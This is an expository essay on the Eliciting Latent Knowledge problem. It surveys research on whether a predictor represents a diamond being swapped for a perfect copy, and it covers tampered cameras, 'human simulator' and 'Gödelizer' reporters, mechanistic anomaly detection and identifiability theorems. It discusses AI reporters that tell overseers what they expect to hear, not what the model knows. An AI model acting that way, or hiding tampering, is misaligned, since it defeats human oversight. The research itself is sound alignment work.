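A predictor can also lack the variable when the question has an answer that anyone could check. Paul Christiano's example, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, uses the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a whole number n is prime. The number n passes if dividing *a*ⁿ by n leaves a remainder of *a*, where *a* is a randomly chosen whole number smaller than n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, 15 fails when *a* is 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15.

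A few numbers that are not prime pass for every choice of *a*. Mathematicians call them Carmichael numbers, and the smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide *a*, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that does not divide *a*, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If the prime does divide *a*, both a⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave a remainder of 0. So all three primes divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and so does their product, 561.

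A prime n meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n and n − 1 divides itself. The number 561 meets it because of a coincidence among its three prime factors.

Christiano imagines people who notice that many numbers pass the test and explain this with the idea of a prime. They then use an AI to search for a number that passes and has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well find a Carmichael number. In his analogy, passing the test corresponds to footage of happy people, primes to people who really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to tampered cameras.

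Suppose the predictor forecasts the result by running only the Fermat test. Its calculation ends in "pass" for both a prime and 561, and no variable records which mechanism was responsible. The latent-variable definition gives no answer, because the translation map has no separate settings to send to "prime" and "not prime". Since the predictor has the number n as an input, one could write a map that looks for factors of n, but the answer would then come from the map's own calculation, not the predictor's.

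Still, 561 is not prime. A question can therefore have an answer even if the predictor has no variable for it, and someone who relied on the definition would need another way to find that answer.

A stronger test exists in this case, the Rabin–Miller test, which also looks at smaller powers of *a*. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67. So 67 × 67 leaves a remainder of 1, which could not happen if 561 were prime, because then 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1. The stronger test takes little extra work, but Christiano sees no obvious way to get to it automatically from the Fermat test. Mathematicians did not have such a test until the 1970s. A training process might likewise find the weaker test and never the stronger one.

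Christiano knows of no real example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. He thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, rewarding honest answers may not help, since training cannot find a method that doesn't exist. Inspecting the predictor more closely would not help either.

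### What trained models keep

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside trained networks to see which distinctions they keep. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they used small machines with known hidden states to generate sequences of symbols, then trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next symbol. An ideal observer of such a sequence would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state and expected the networks to represent it.

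Their first machine has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states form a fractal. The team fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the ideal probabilities, and the map's output reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fractal collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting method alone did not produce the pattern.

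The second machine produces two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. Not all of the distinctions were present in the final layer, and the team found the full set only by combining all the layers.

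This is good evidence that a network can keep more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. But every distinction in the experiment affects some later symbol, so keeping it helps the network predict. The result agrees with the theory of causal states and does not show that a network would keep a distinction that affects no later symbol.

A linear map of this sort can seem to find a variable that isn't there. Suppose a network tracks only the probability q that there is a stone on the pedestal, and the experimenters assume that nine stones in ten are copies. The ideal probability that there is a copy on the pedestal is then 0.9q. A linear map can multiply q by 0.9, so it will fit perfectly even though nothing in the network distinguishes copies from originals.

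A better experiment would include some sequences with the swap plan and others with maintenance, so that the probability of a copy varied while the later symbols stayed the same. Even then, success would be hard to interpret, because a transformer has access to earlier symbols and the map might pick up a record of the plan rather than a conclusion about the stone.

In other experiments, networks have forecast well but lacked a variable that a physicist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer on their positions at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The team then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples that gave the gravitational force at each point. A model that already represented forces should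 have learned to predict them easily, but this one predicted them poorly. When the team searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow nearly the same orbit even though the force on the heavy one is greater. The model therefore could not have learned the exact size of every force from positions alone. Positions are enough to work out that the force points towards the sun and how it weakens with distance, but the model's laws bore no resemblance to Newton's.

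Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave each model small artificial tasks in which the right output depended only on the state of the board. They checked whether the model gave the same output for sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and different outputs for sequences that lead to different boards. The models tended instead to group boards by which moves were legal next. Two boards can allow the same next moves and still lead to different games, so the models grouped together boards that, according to the theory of causal states, a perfect predictor must distinguish.

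The results may be compatible with those of Shai and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because the methods measure different things. A linear map shows what information can be extracted from a network, while further training on a new task shows what the network most readily builds on. A network might represent the whole board in a form that a linear map can recover, yet rely mostly on the list of legal moves when it learns something new. Both teams used simulated data, and a model trained on many kinds of data might behave differently. Still, a variable that would help explain the observations can be missing or hard to use, so we should be even more cautious about assuming that a predictor has a variable that explains none of them.

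### When a feature counts as the predictor's view

Suppose researchers find a feature inside a predictor that is high for copies and low for originals in every checkable case. The feature may represent a person's belief about the stone rather than the predictor's own estimate of whether it is a copy. A predictor of the SmartVault also has to forecast what people will do. To forecast whether a guard will raise the alarm, it may calculate what the guard believes about the stone, and to forecast a buyer's offer, what an expert would conclude. In easy cases all these beliefs agree. With a perfect copy, the guard may wrongly believe the stone is an original, and a reporter that had learned to read the guard's belief would give the same wrong answer.

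The predictor might also combine the estimates of several internal parts. A reporter could learn to read one part that usually agrees with the combined estimate, and give wrong answers when the two differ. Or the estimate may be implicit in how several features interact, with no single feature for the reporter to read. The reporter would then have to infer the estimate, and might guess at some of it.

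In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They wrote the criteria for statements in text, but we can apply them to the stone.

Accuracy means the feature is mostly right in cases where people know the answer and expect the model to get it right. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because many other properties match the truth in such cases. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a method that identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. With stones, a feature that meant "the plan included a command to start the machine" could match the truth in every case people had checked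 but still be wrong whenever the machine started and then failed.

Coherence requires that the estimated probabilities of "original" and "copy" add up to 1, and that rewording the question does not change the answer. We can check this without knowing the truth, even for a stone that nobody can test, but the guard's beliefs may be coherent too.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading the feature to work across different subjects. For the copied stone, this requirement matters most, because people can check the feature on copies of visibly flawed stones but must assume that it means the same thing for flawless ones. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in language models: the pattern that marks a true statement can differ even between closely related types of statement, such as positive and negated sentences about cities.

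The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the feature as a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the feature and checking whether the output changes as it should. For instance, if a language model classifies "Paris is in France" as true, reversing the feature for truth should make the model more likely to answer "false".

This test cannot work directly on the perfect copy. Changing the feature from "copy" to "original" should leave every forecast about the stone unchanged, because any future footage is as likely with one as with the other. But the forecasts would also stay unchanged if the predictor ignored the feature. Researchers could instead run the test on flawed stones, where the change should make the forecast footage show a flaw that the copy lacks. They would then need uniformity to apply the result to flawless stones.

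The Game of Life allows a more direct test. Researchers could add a glider aimed at column 700 to the predictor's internal picture of the grid and see whether the forecast counts depend on where the block is. If they do, the predictor uses the block's position in its calculations, even though no glider will ever arrive in the actual grid.

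## What ties a hidden variable to a human word

Suppose a predictor has a variable with one value for stones that the machine replaced and another for stones it left alone. Inside the predictor, these values are only numbers. The latent-variable definition gives an answer in English once a translation map sends the first value to "copy" and the second to "original". Something has to make this map right and a map that swaps the two words wrong.

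In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues picture the intended map as going from the predictor to reality and then to the person. If *f* takes a state of the predictor to the state of the world it represents, and *g* takes a state of the world to a person's description of it, then

t(z) = g(f(z))

The researchers cannot specify *f* and *g* precisely, but they can continue their work because they only need examples in which a method clearly fails. In some examples, such as gliders in the Game of Life, the right map is obvious.

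The footnote is less helpful in the case of the perfect copy. It identifies *f* as the correspondence that makes the predictions good. But a second correspondence that swaps the states for "original" and "copy" fits the predictor's success at forecasting footage equally well, because any given footage is equally likely under both states.

Inspecting the world directly can't settle which human word a hidden variable matches, either. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "radical interpreter", who knows every physical fact and has to work out what an unknown language means. Abram Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, objects that we would first have to choose a form in which to give the interpreter these facts, so our account of meaning would depend on an assumption about what reality is made of. Demski prefers to imagine one limited agent, Alice, judging another, Bob. Alice translates Bob's beliefs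 and her own into a shared language, in which "on my left" becomes "to the west", and then compares them.

One of Demski's proposals turns this into a calculation. People would build a model that gives joint probabilities to events they can describe and to the predictor's internal calculations, and then work out

P(the stone is a copy | the predictor's internal state)

On this account, a variable means "copy" to the extent that it is evidence of a copy. But the model must already contain the probability of a copy for each internal state, even when the predictor uses unfamiliar concepts. Demski points out that someone would have to solve a translation problem before using the model to translate.

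### Truth under some interpretation is cheap

A more direct approach is to choose a map that agrees with every answer people are confident in, but too many maps do this. Suppose the predictor has ten yes-or-no variables, and so 1,024 possible settings, and people have established the right answer for 200 of them. A map can agree with all 200 and give any answers for the other 824, so 2⁸²⁴ maps pass. For any one unchecked setting, exactly half of those maps give "original".

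The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that knowing whether every sentence was true would not settle what words mean. For example, a world might contain three objects: a diamond on a pedestal, and a fragile egg and a fragile lamp on the floor. The table gives the usual interpretation of five expressions and another that shifts everything by one place.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
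|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the egg |
| "the egg" | the egg | the lamp |
| "the lamp" | the lamp | the diamond |
| "is on the pedestal" | applies to the diamond | applies to the egg |
| "is fragile" | applies to the egg and the lamp | applies to the lamp and the diamond |

"The diamond is on the pedestal" is true under both interpretations. Under the second, "the diamond" refers to the egg, and "is on the pedestal" applies to the egg. The two changes also cancel in every other sentence made from these expressions, including "exactly one thing is on the pedestal". Putnam extended the method to all possible worlds, so that the reinterpreted sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances as the originals. In his best-known example, a sentence about a cat on a mat becomes one about cherries and trees. He took the argument to support the view that truth is internal to a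 conceptual scheme.

The permutation leaves every answer unchanged, so it does no harm to someone who only wants correct answers. But when people know only some of the answers, an interpretation can match those and still get others wrong. Suppose people have labelled every sentence about the three objects except those containing "is the original". An interpretation can then apply that phrase to any of the eight possible sets of objects without contradicting the labels.

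A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses this kind of reasoning to restate ELK in terms of logic. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, the predictor's internal state supplies the objects, and training searches for a dictionary that makes the sentences true. A reporter may apply its dictionary faithfully and still have the wrong one, such as one that maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. A person translating between two human languages can get corrections from speakers of both, but here all the corrections come from the teacher. More labels help because few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure, so a scrambled dictionary will usually make a mistake eventually.

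Some reporters could avoid even these mistakes by first working out what the teacher would say, then constructing an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes it true. The post calls these reporters "Gödelizers", after Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. When asked about a copied stone, a Gödelizer works out that the teacher would say "original", then finds a feature of the predictor's state that "original" can refer to. It may use a different interpretation for the next question. Its answers match those of a human simulator, but each is true of the predictor's state under some interpretation.

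Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about reading a network's knowledge directly from its internals. If a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of those internals, a reporter can easily introduce the structure that researchers hope to find. The risk is greatest when the translation is more complicated than the predictor.

### Where acceptable maps disagree

Suppose that in every case people can check, the machine worked on a stone with a visible flaw, and the copy lacked the flaw. Three maps fit all these cases:

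| Map | Gives "copy" when | Flawed stone, replaced | Flawless stone, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | the machine replaced the stone | copy | copy |
| Patchwork | the machine replaced the stone and the old stone had a flaw | copy | original |
| Resemblance | some test could tell the present stone from the earlier one | copy | original |

The maps give different answers only for the perfect copy. No later discovery can show that an answer about it is wrong, so we have to choose between the maps using something other than labels.

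A preference for simplicity counts against the patchwork map because that map needs an extra condition. If every additional bit of description halves a map's weight, a condition that takes 20 bits to state makes the map about a million times less likely. The same preference excludes nearly all of the 2⁸²⁴ maps, since most are long lists of arbitrary answers. It does little to help choose between replacement and resemblance, because both rules are short.

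Penalising complicated reporters can favour a human simulator over a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered such a penalty in the hope that the simulator would be more complicated, because it has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the size of that model depends only on people, while a direct translator may have to grow as the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed, from solid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. In their Game of Life example, the translator stores the cell pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict the objects grow more slowly, so the simulator may be shorter when the objects are large enough.

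Christiano and colleagues also describe a way to shorten the translator. Instead of a full definition of "diamond", it would store a few facts, such as that diamonds are a rare arrangement of particles, occur in the earth's mantle, and are hard and sparkly. A search would then look for a function of the predictor's variables that fits those facts and everything else people know about diamonds. The stored facts would also have to rule out human simulators, and Christiano and colleagues are not sure that any suitable set of facts does. Even a successful search would identify only a kind of stone, so it would not distinguish a particular diamond from a perfect copy.

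### Causes and effects

We could also require a variable to have the same causes and effects as the thing it stands for. People expect the diamond to disappear from the footage if it is removed, so changing the variable for "the diamond is on the pedestal" should make the diamond disappear from the forecast. This rules out the dictionary that maps "diamond" to the representation of eggs. People may be wrong about what causes what, so Demski suggests comparing a reporter with several causal models and weighting each by how probable people think it is.

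The test can reject a correct map if the predictor infers earlier events from later ones. When a predictor runs a Bayes net forwards, its calculations follow the order of events. Another method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts with a guess for every unknown variable and keeps revising each one in light of the others. Changing the later footage then changes the variable for the diamond, although the footage has no effect on the actual diamond. To avoid this, we would have to compare people's causal beliefs with the predictor's representation of causes, which requires the translation we are looking for.

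In Demski's next version, the reporter must also alter the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if, say, someone had removed the diamond. The reporter must then answer other questions from the altered predictor without being told what changed. A bad reporter could record the change in one part of the predictor, read it back, and work out what a person would believe in that situation. Demski notes that this reporter would always read the same part, which might make it detectable.

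A perfect copy has causes but no observable effects, so a test based on causal role can use only the causes. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* takes this kind of approach, suggesting that an action counts as "not stealing the diamond" if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason. Researchers would find an explanation of why the diamond keeps appearing when there is no tampering, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case.

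This is the most useful causal test for a difference that can't be observed. A stone usually appears on camera because it stayed where somebody put it, but a perfect copy appears there because a machine built it to match. The test therefore favours replacement over resemblance, provided the predictor represents the machine's work.

But "abnormal" does not mean "copy". If a new machine lifts the diamond out, cleans it and puts it back, the explanation changes but the stone is still the original. If somebody had been replacing stones unnoticed in the footage that defined "normal", the test would accept further replacements. The Center treats the meaning of the word as secondary because it ultimately cares about whether people who appear to be safe really are.

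### Origins and natural properties

Two things can have the same structure and differ only in what they represent. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a model of the solar system that someone might mistake for a model of an atom if it had no labels. Where the model came from may determine which of the two it represents. Similarly, the name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones.

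The post suggests following a predictor's variables in the same way, starting when each one forms during training. If researchers know that the next batch of data will contain many cats, they can watch for the part of the network that begins to recognise cats. They could do this while the network is still small enough to understand, and use each interpretation as a starting point for the next. This would exclude many scrambled dictionaries, because a variable that formed when diamonds first appeared in the training data is unlikely to stand for eggs.

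The history of a variable may still fit several meanings. A variable learned from footage of ordinary diamonds could stand for "original diamond", "diamond" or "sparkling stone", since each diamond in the footage was all three. Meanings can also change without any break in the chain. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island by mistake. Christiano and colleagues recognise a similar danger in letting an optimiser improve a person's model of the world. The optimiser might keep a familiar node but change what it stands for, which could be worse than deleting the node if nobody noticed.

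The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that a word refers to the most natural property that fits people's use of it well enough. Natural properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things, while others, such as "is a diamond on weekdays or an egg at weekends", group things arbitrarily. Lewis's view excludes the permuted meaning of "is on the pedestal" and counts strongly against the patchwork map. Preferring natural properties differs from preferring short maps, because a predictor with strange variables might have a short rule for an arbitrary property.

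Favouring natural properties gives the wrong result when people care about a less natural one. The original diamond and its copy share the natural property of being made of carbon atoms in a diamond lattice. Being the stone that someone put on the pedestal on Monday is a less natural property, since it depends on one object's past. Lewis's principle supports calling the copy a real diamond, and most people would agree. But it may also support calling the replacement the original, because the two stones are alike.

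People's answers about described cases can help here, even if nobody can check the stone. Asked about a machine that takes a diamond apart and builds a matching one from other atoms, most people would say the result is not the original. Christiano and colleagues accept that a model understands a question if it can predict human answers to almost any hypothetical question that might clarify the terms. Those predictions would favour the replacement map. The map would also need variables for "takes apart" and "other atoms", but people can check these expressions in many ordinary cases. Beyond those cases, they would again have to rely on uniformity.

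### Concepts that do not line up

Some human concepts have no exact match in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that attributes it to viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for that sort of pattern. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, since something real produces the patterns people explain with that word. If a terrorist had looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone, the AI should answer that there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness looked the same.

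A mistaken concept can have a usable translation if something real plays enough of its role, but it is unclear how much is enough. The theory that bad air causes disease predicts that opening the windows will help. Doing so helps against a virus in the air, but not against one that guests pick up from a door handle. Christiano and colleagues regard such questions as philosophical and would not reject a method because it answered them incorrectly.

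In the Alignment Forum post's example, the human concept of jade is too coarse. It is 1763, a century before anyone discovers that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The vault holds jadeite, and a plan would turn it into nephrite. The predictor distinguishes the two minerals. If people ask whether the jade will still be in the vault afterwards, a reporter can truthfully answer "yes", but if jadeite is what matters to them, that answer leaves out the most important fact, which is that the jadeite will be gone.

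The post proposes that the reporter should sometimes warn that its answer glosses over details "beyond your ken". To decide when, the reporter scores every candidate answer under each way people might later refine their concepts, possibly weighting each refinement by how likely people are to adopt it. If the scores vary little across refinements, it gives the answer with the highest average score. If they vary a lot, it gives the best answer under the unrefined concept and adds the warning.

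Here is the procedure for the answer "there is jade in the vault", with invented weights:

| Refined meaning of "jade" | Weight | Jadeite left alone | Jadeite turned into nephrite | Lump stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either mineral | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jadeite only | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nephrite only | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Variance | | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0 |

The theft produces a plain "no", and the transformation produces a high variance, as intended. But the variance is almost as high when nobody touches the lump, because "jade" was ambiguous from the start. With a threshold of 0.1, the reporter would attach the warning both to the transformation and to the untouched lump. It could instead compare each refined answer before and after the plan. The answers stay the same for the untouched lump, but the transformation reverses them under two of the three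 meanings.

The result also depends on which refinements the reporter considers. If it considered every possible refinement, including "jade that nobody has moved since Tuesday", it would attach the warning to almost everything. The post acknowledges that deciding what is relevant is difficult, and the decision may depend on what people value. In a forum discussion of a related problem, one contributor imagines surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image. Doing the same to a diamond would not matter to anyone, but the dog starves, even though every organ looks healthy, because its reversed molecules cannot digest any food on Earth.

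A reporter could drop the warnings and answer in terms of the concepts people will eventually adopt. According to the post, people today would misunderstand it. Suppose they use "water" for both water and moonshine, and a thief replaces their bottle of moonshine with real water. A reporter using the refined meaning will report a bottle of water in the vault, and the owners will think nothing has happened. Warnings avoid this mistake, but they become more common as the predictor's knowledge outgrows people's. People must then either trust plans they don't understand or allow only plans they do understand and lose much of the predictor's advantage.

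The same procedure helps separate two kinds of doubt about the copied diamond. Suppose "original" has a weight of 0.8 for meaning "the same stone with an unbroken history" and 0.2 for meaning "a stone with the same structure". If the machine works nine times in ten, the probability of "copy" is 0.9 under the first meaning and 0 under the second. The weighted average, 0.72, mixes uncertainty about the machine with uncertainty about the word. If a reporter gave the two probabilities separately, people could decide which meaning they had in mind and would know that the remaining doubt was about the machine.

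## How equally good predictors can give different answers

A reporter can separate uncertainty about the machine from uncertainty about what "original" means, but its estimate about the machine still comes from one predictor. Another predictor might forecast every observation just as well and give a different estimate.

Two predictors are observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability under every course of action:

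P_A(o | a) = P_B(o | a) for every record o and every course of action a

### Three predictors of one stone

Take the plan in which a machine may replace the diamond with a perfect copy, after which people test the stone. Predictor A gives a copy a probability of 0.9. Predictor B has the same variable but gives a copy 0.2. Predictor C has merged the two cases and represents only "a stone". Their probabilities that the stone will pass a test are:

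A: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.98

B: 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.98

C: 0.98

The three predictors also agree about longer series, since all assign the probability 0.98ᵏ × 0.02ⁿ⁻ᵏ to any particular record of n tests with k passes. They therefore always get the same score in training. Someone who starts out thinking that A is twice as likely as B to be right will still think so after a million tests, because the results multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Yet the latent-variable definition gives 0.9 with predictor A, 0.2 with B and no answer with C.

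Two predictors are equivalent only if they agree on every possible test, including those nobody has tried. Suppose two predictors agree about the ten kinds of test people have tried but not about an eleventh. Both fit all the data so far, but the eleventh test would distinguish them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the similar point that two networks can arrange one set of inputs the same way internally and still differ on other inputs. More testing could settle disagreements of this kind, but A, B and C would still disagree after every possible test.

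### How the variables can differ

A and B draw the same distinction and disagree only about how probable each side is, perhaps because they started with different estimates of how likely the machine's settings are to be correct. C does not draw the distinction. Predictors can also divide up the possibilities differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful to them.

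Suppose the machine can rebuild a diamond either from new carbon or from the diamond's own carbon. Suppose also that a slow exchange of atoms sometimes replaces the carbon in a stone that the machine has left alone. Predictor D keeps track of both facts:

| | Old carbon | New carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine rebuilt the stone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Machine left the stone alone | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
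| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

D makes finer divisions than A. The entries in the first row add up to A's 0.9, but you can't work them out from that total. Predictor E records only where the carbon came from, so it has the column totals. Its division is neither finer nor coarser than A's, because knowing whether the machine rebuilt a stone doesn't determine which carbon is in it, or vice versa.

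If all these stones pass each test with probability 0.98, D and E are observationally equivalent to A. People who apply the word "copy" to A's variable get 0.9, and people who apply it to E's variable get 0.62. D contains both figures, so they do not conflict as A's and B's do. They differ because the two groups mean different things by "copy". If people decide that only a stone rebuilt from new carbon is a copy, the answer is 0.6, and neither A nor E has the variables needed to calculate it.

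### What related cases can settle

People may be able to learn about the machine from stones that they can test. Suppose that in a series of similar sequences some copies crack visibly within a week, originals never crack, and a crack appears in 4.5% of sequences. Let q be the share of sequences that produce a copy and c the share of copies that crack. The data determine only their product:

q × c = 0.045

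The machine might make copies in 90% of sequences, with 5% of the copies cracking, or in 45% of sequences, with 10% cracking. B's 20% also fits, if 22.5% of the copies crack. Since every cracked stone is a copy, the data rule out a share of copies below 4.5%, but they allow any share above that.

The two accounts give different probabilities that a stone still uncracked after the week is a copy. The probability is 0.9 × 0.95 / 0.955, or about 0.90, under the first account and 0.45 × 0.9 / 0.955, or about 0.42, under the second.

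Measuring the crack rate independently would settle the matter. People could watch the machine build copies of stones with visible flaws, so that they know each result is a copy, and count how many crack. If 5% do, the share of copies in the original series is 0.045 / 0.05 = 0.9. They would need a lot of stones, because even if 50 out of 1,000 known copies crack, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.4%, which puts the share between about 0.7 and 1.

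A second week of observation could also help, if a copy that survives the first week is just as likely to crack in the second. New cracks would then appear in 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.28% of sequences on the first account and 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.05% on the second. Telling these rates apart reliably would take tens of thousands of sequences. The method also fails if the weakest copies crack first, because the rate would then fall in the second week for a different reason.

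The perfect copy comes from a sequence where copies never crack. To apply the 0.9 there, we have to assume that the same mechanism operates in both kinds of sequence, and we made a similar assumption in going from flawed stones to flawless ones. A revised predictor B could give 0.9 for sequences where copies can crack, keep 0.2 for those where they can't, and forecast as well as A.

The assumption is more reasonable if both kinds of sequence send the same commands to the same machine and differ only in the grade of carbon, since few engineers would then expect very different success rates. But if making a copy that never cracks requires a slower, more delicate process, the machine might fail much more often, and nobody would ever see a crack that revealed these failures.

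### When observations determine the hidden variables

Statisticians study this problem as identifiability. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. In its example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer simulates a coin flip by drawing a hidden number z from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then showing heads if z is above zero and tails otherwise.

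The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 84% whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 10. But the probability that z is above 5 is about 0.00003 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, and no number of tosses would be evidence for one figure over the other.

The problem gets harder when the hidden variables can combine in any smooth way to produce the observations. The French mathematician Georges Darmois showed in the early 1950s that requiring the variables to be statistically independent of one another is then not enough to identify the right ones.

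We can describe a person by their height and the percentile of their weight among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height by construction, and the two together determine both height and weight. We could also start with weight and calculate a height percentile, or start with some mixture of height and weight. Every choice gives a pair of independent variables that fits the data perfectly.

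Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), a nonlinear model without further restrictions is never identifiable, and infinitely many sets of independent variables fit the data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied networks meant to give each factor in an image, such as an object's position or colour, its own variable. For any model with at least two independent hidden variables, they showed that another model gives images the same probabilities, though each of its variables depends on all the variables in the first. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without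 labels they could not tell which models had separated the factors well.

The later *Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that more data would not help. A model may still find the intended factors if its built-in biases happen to suit the data.

The two models in this theorem contain the same information, because each set of variables can be calculated from the other. Someone who knew the conversion could read the same facts from either. But no conversion would reconcile A's 0.9 with B's 0.2, or recover a distinction that C lacks.

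Extra structure in the data, such as change over time, can make a model identifiable. If each hidden variable depends on its own past and not on the others, a correct set of variables must remain independent across every time lag, which rules out many false solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues report that, under some technical conditions, this requirement determines the variables except for their order and the scale on which each is measured.

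*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models that predict the effects of actions. The proof assumes that the hidden state changes linearly with Gaussian noise, that actions vary enough in every direction, and that each part of the state is sufficiently predictable. Under these assumptions, a model with the smallest possible prediction error recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection, together with the average effect of every action.

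Both results also assume that the map from hidden states to observations is invertible, so that two different states never produce the same observation. *CausalWAM* (2026), which studies models that forecast and act, makes the same assumption. A diamond and its perfect copy produce the same observations, so these theorems do not apply to that case.

### Agents that must know their environment

Other theorems start from what an agent can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose decision, such as a medical diagnosis, does not change the environment. They assume that the agent is told about each change to the environment and still makes nearly optimal decisions across a large set of changes covering every variable. For almost all such tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct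 an approximate causal model of everything that influences its success.

A bet on the stone shows roughly how the reconstruction works. The agent says "original" or "copy" and wins if it is right. We introduce a known chance, λ, that somebody puts the untouched original back. An agent that gives "copy" a probability of 0.9 should switch its bet to "original" once 0.9 × (1 − λ) falls below 0.5, which happens at λ = 4/9, so we can work out the 0.9 from the λ at which it switches. An agent that gives "copy" a probability of 0.2 starts by betting on "original", so we would instead make λ a known chance that somebody puts a copy there, and the agent should switch at λ = 3/8.

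This reveals the probability that each agent uses. We could know that the probability is right only if we knew that the agent wins as often as possible, and nobody can score bets on a perfect copy. The theorem is about agents that already perform well, and Richens and Everitt point out that an agent still cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The theorem also covers only what influences the agent's success, and the copy does not influence a predictor's success.

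Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue goals with several steps. Suppose an agent's chance of reaching any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices, one can then estimate the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

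√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. The choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes give no useful information about these probabilities.

This theorem requires the agent to observe the full state of its environment, so it could see which stone was a copy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that requirement. Its proof works even if every state looks the same, so it seems to cover the case of the perfect copy.

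It works because the goals refer to the underlying states. An agent that does nearly as well as possible at goals such as "end up with the original" must have the relevant probabilities, though it may not know when it has reached a goal. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Training a predictor on footage sets goals that refer only to observations.

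### Hidden variables that carry over between models

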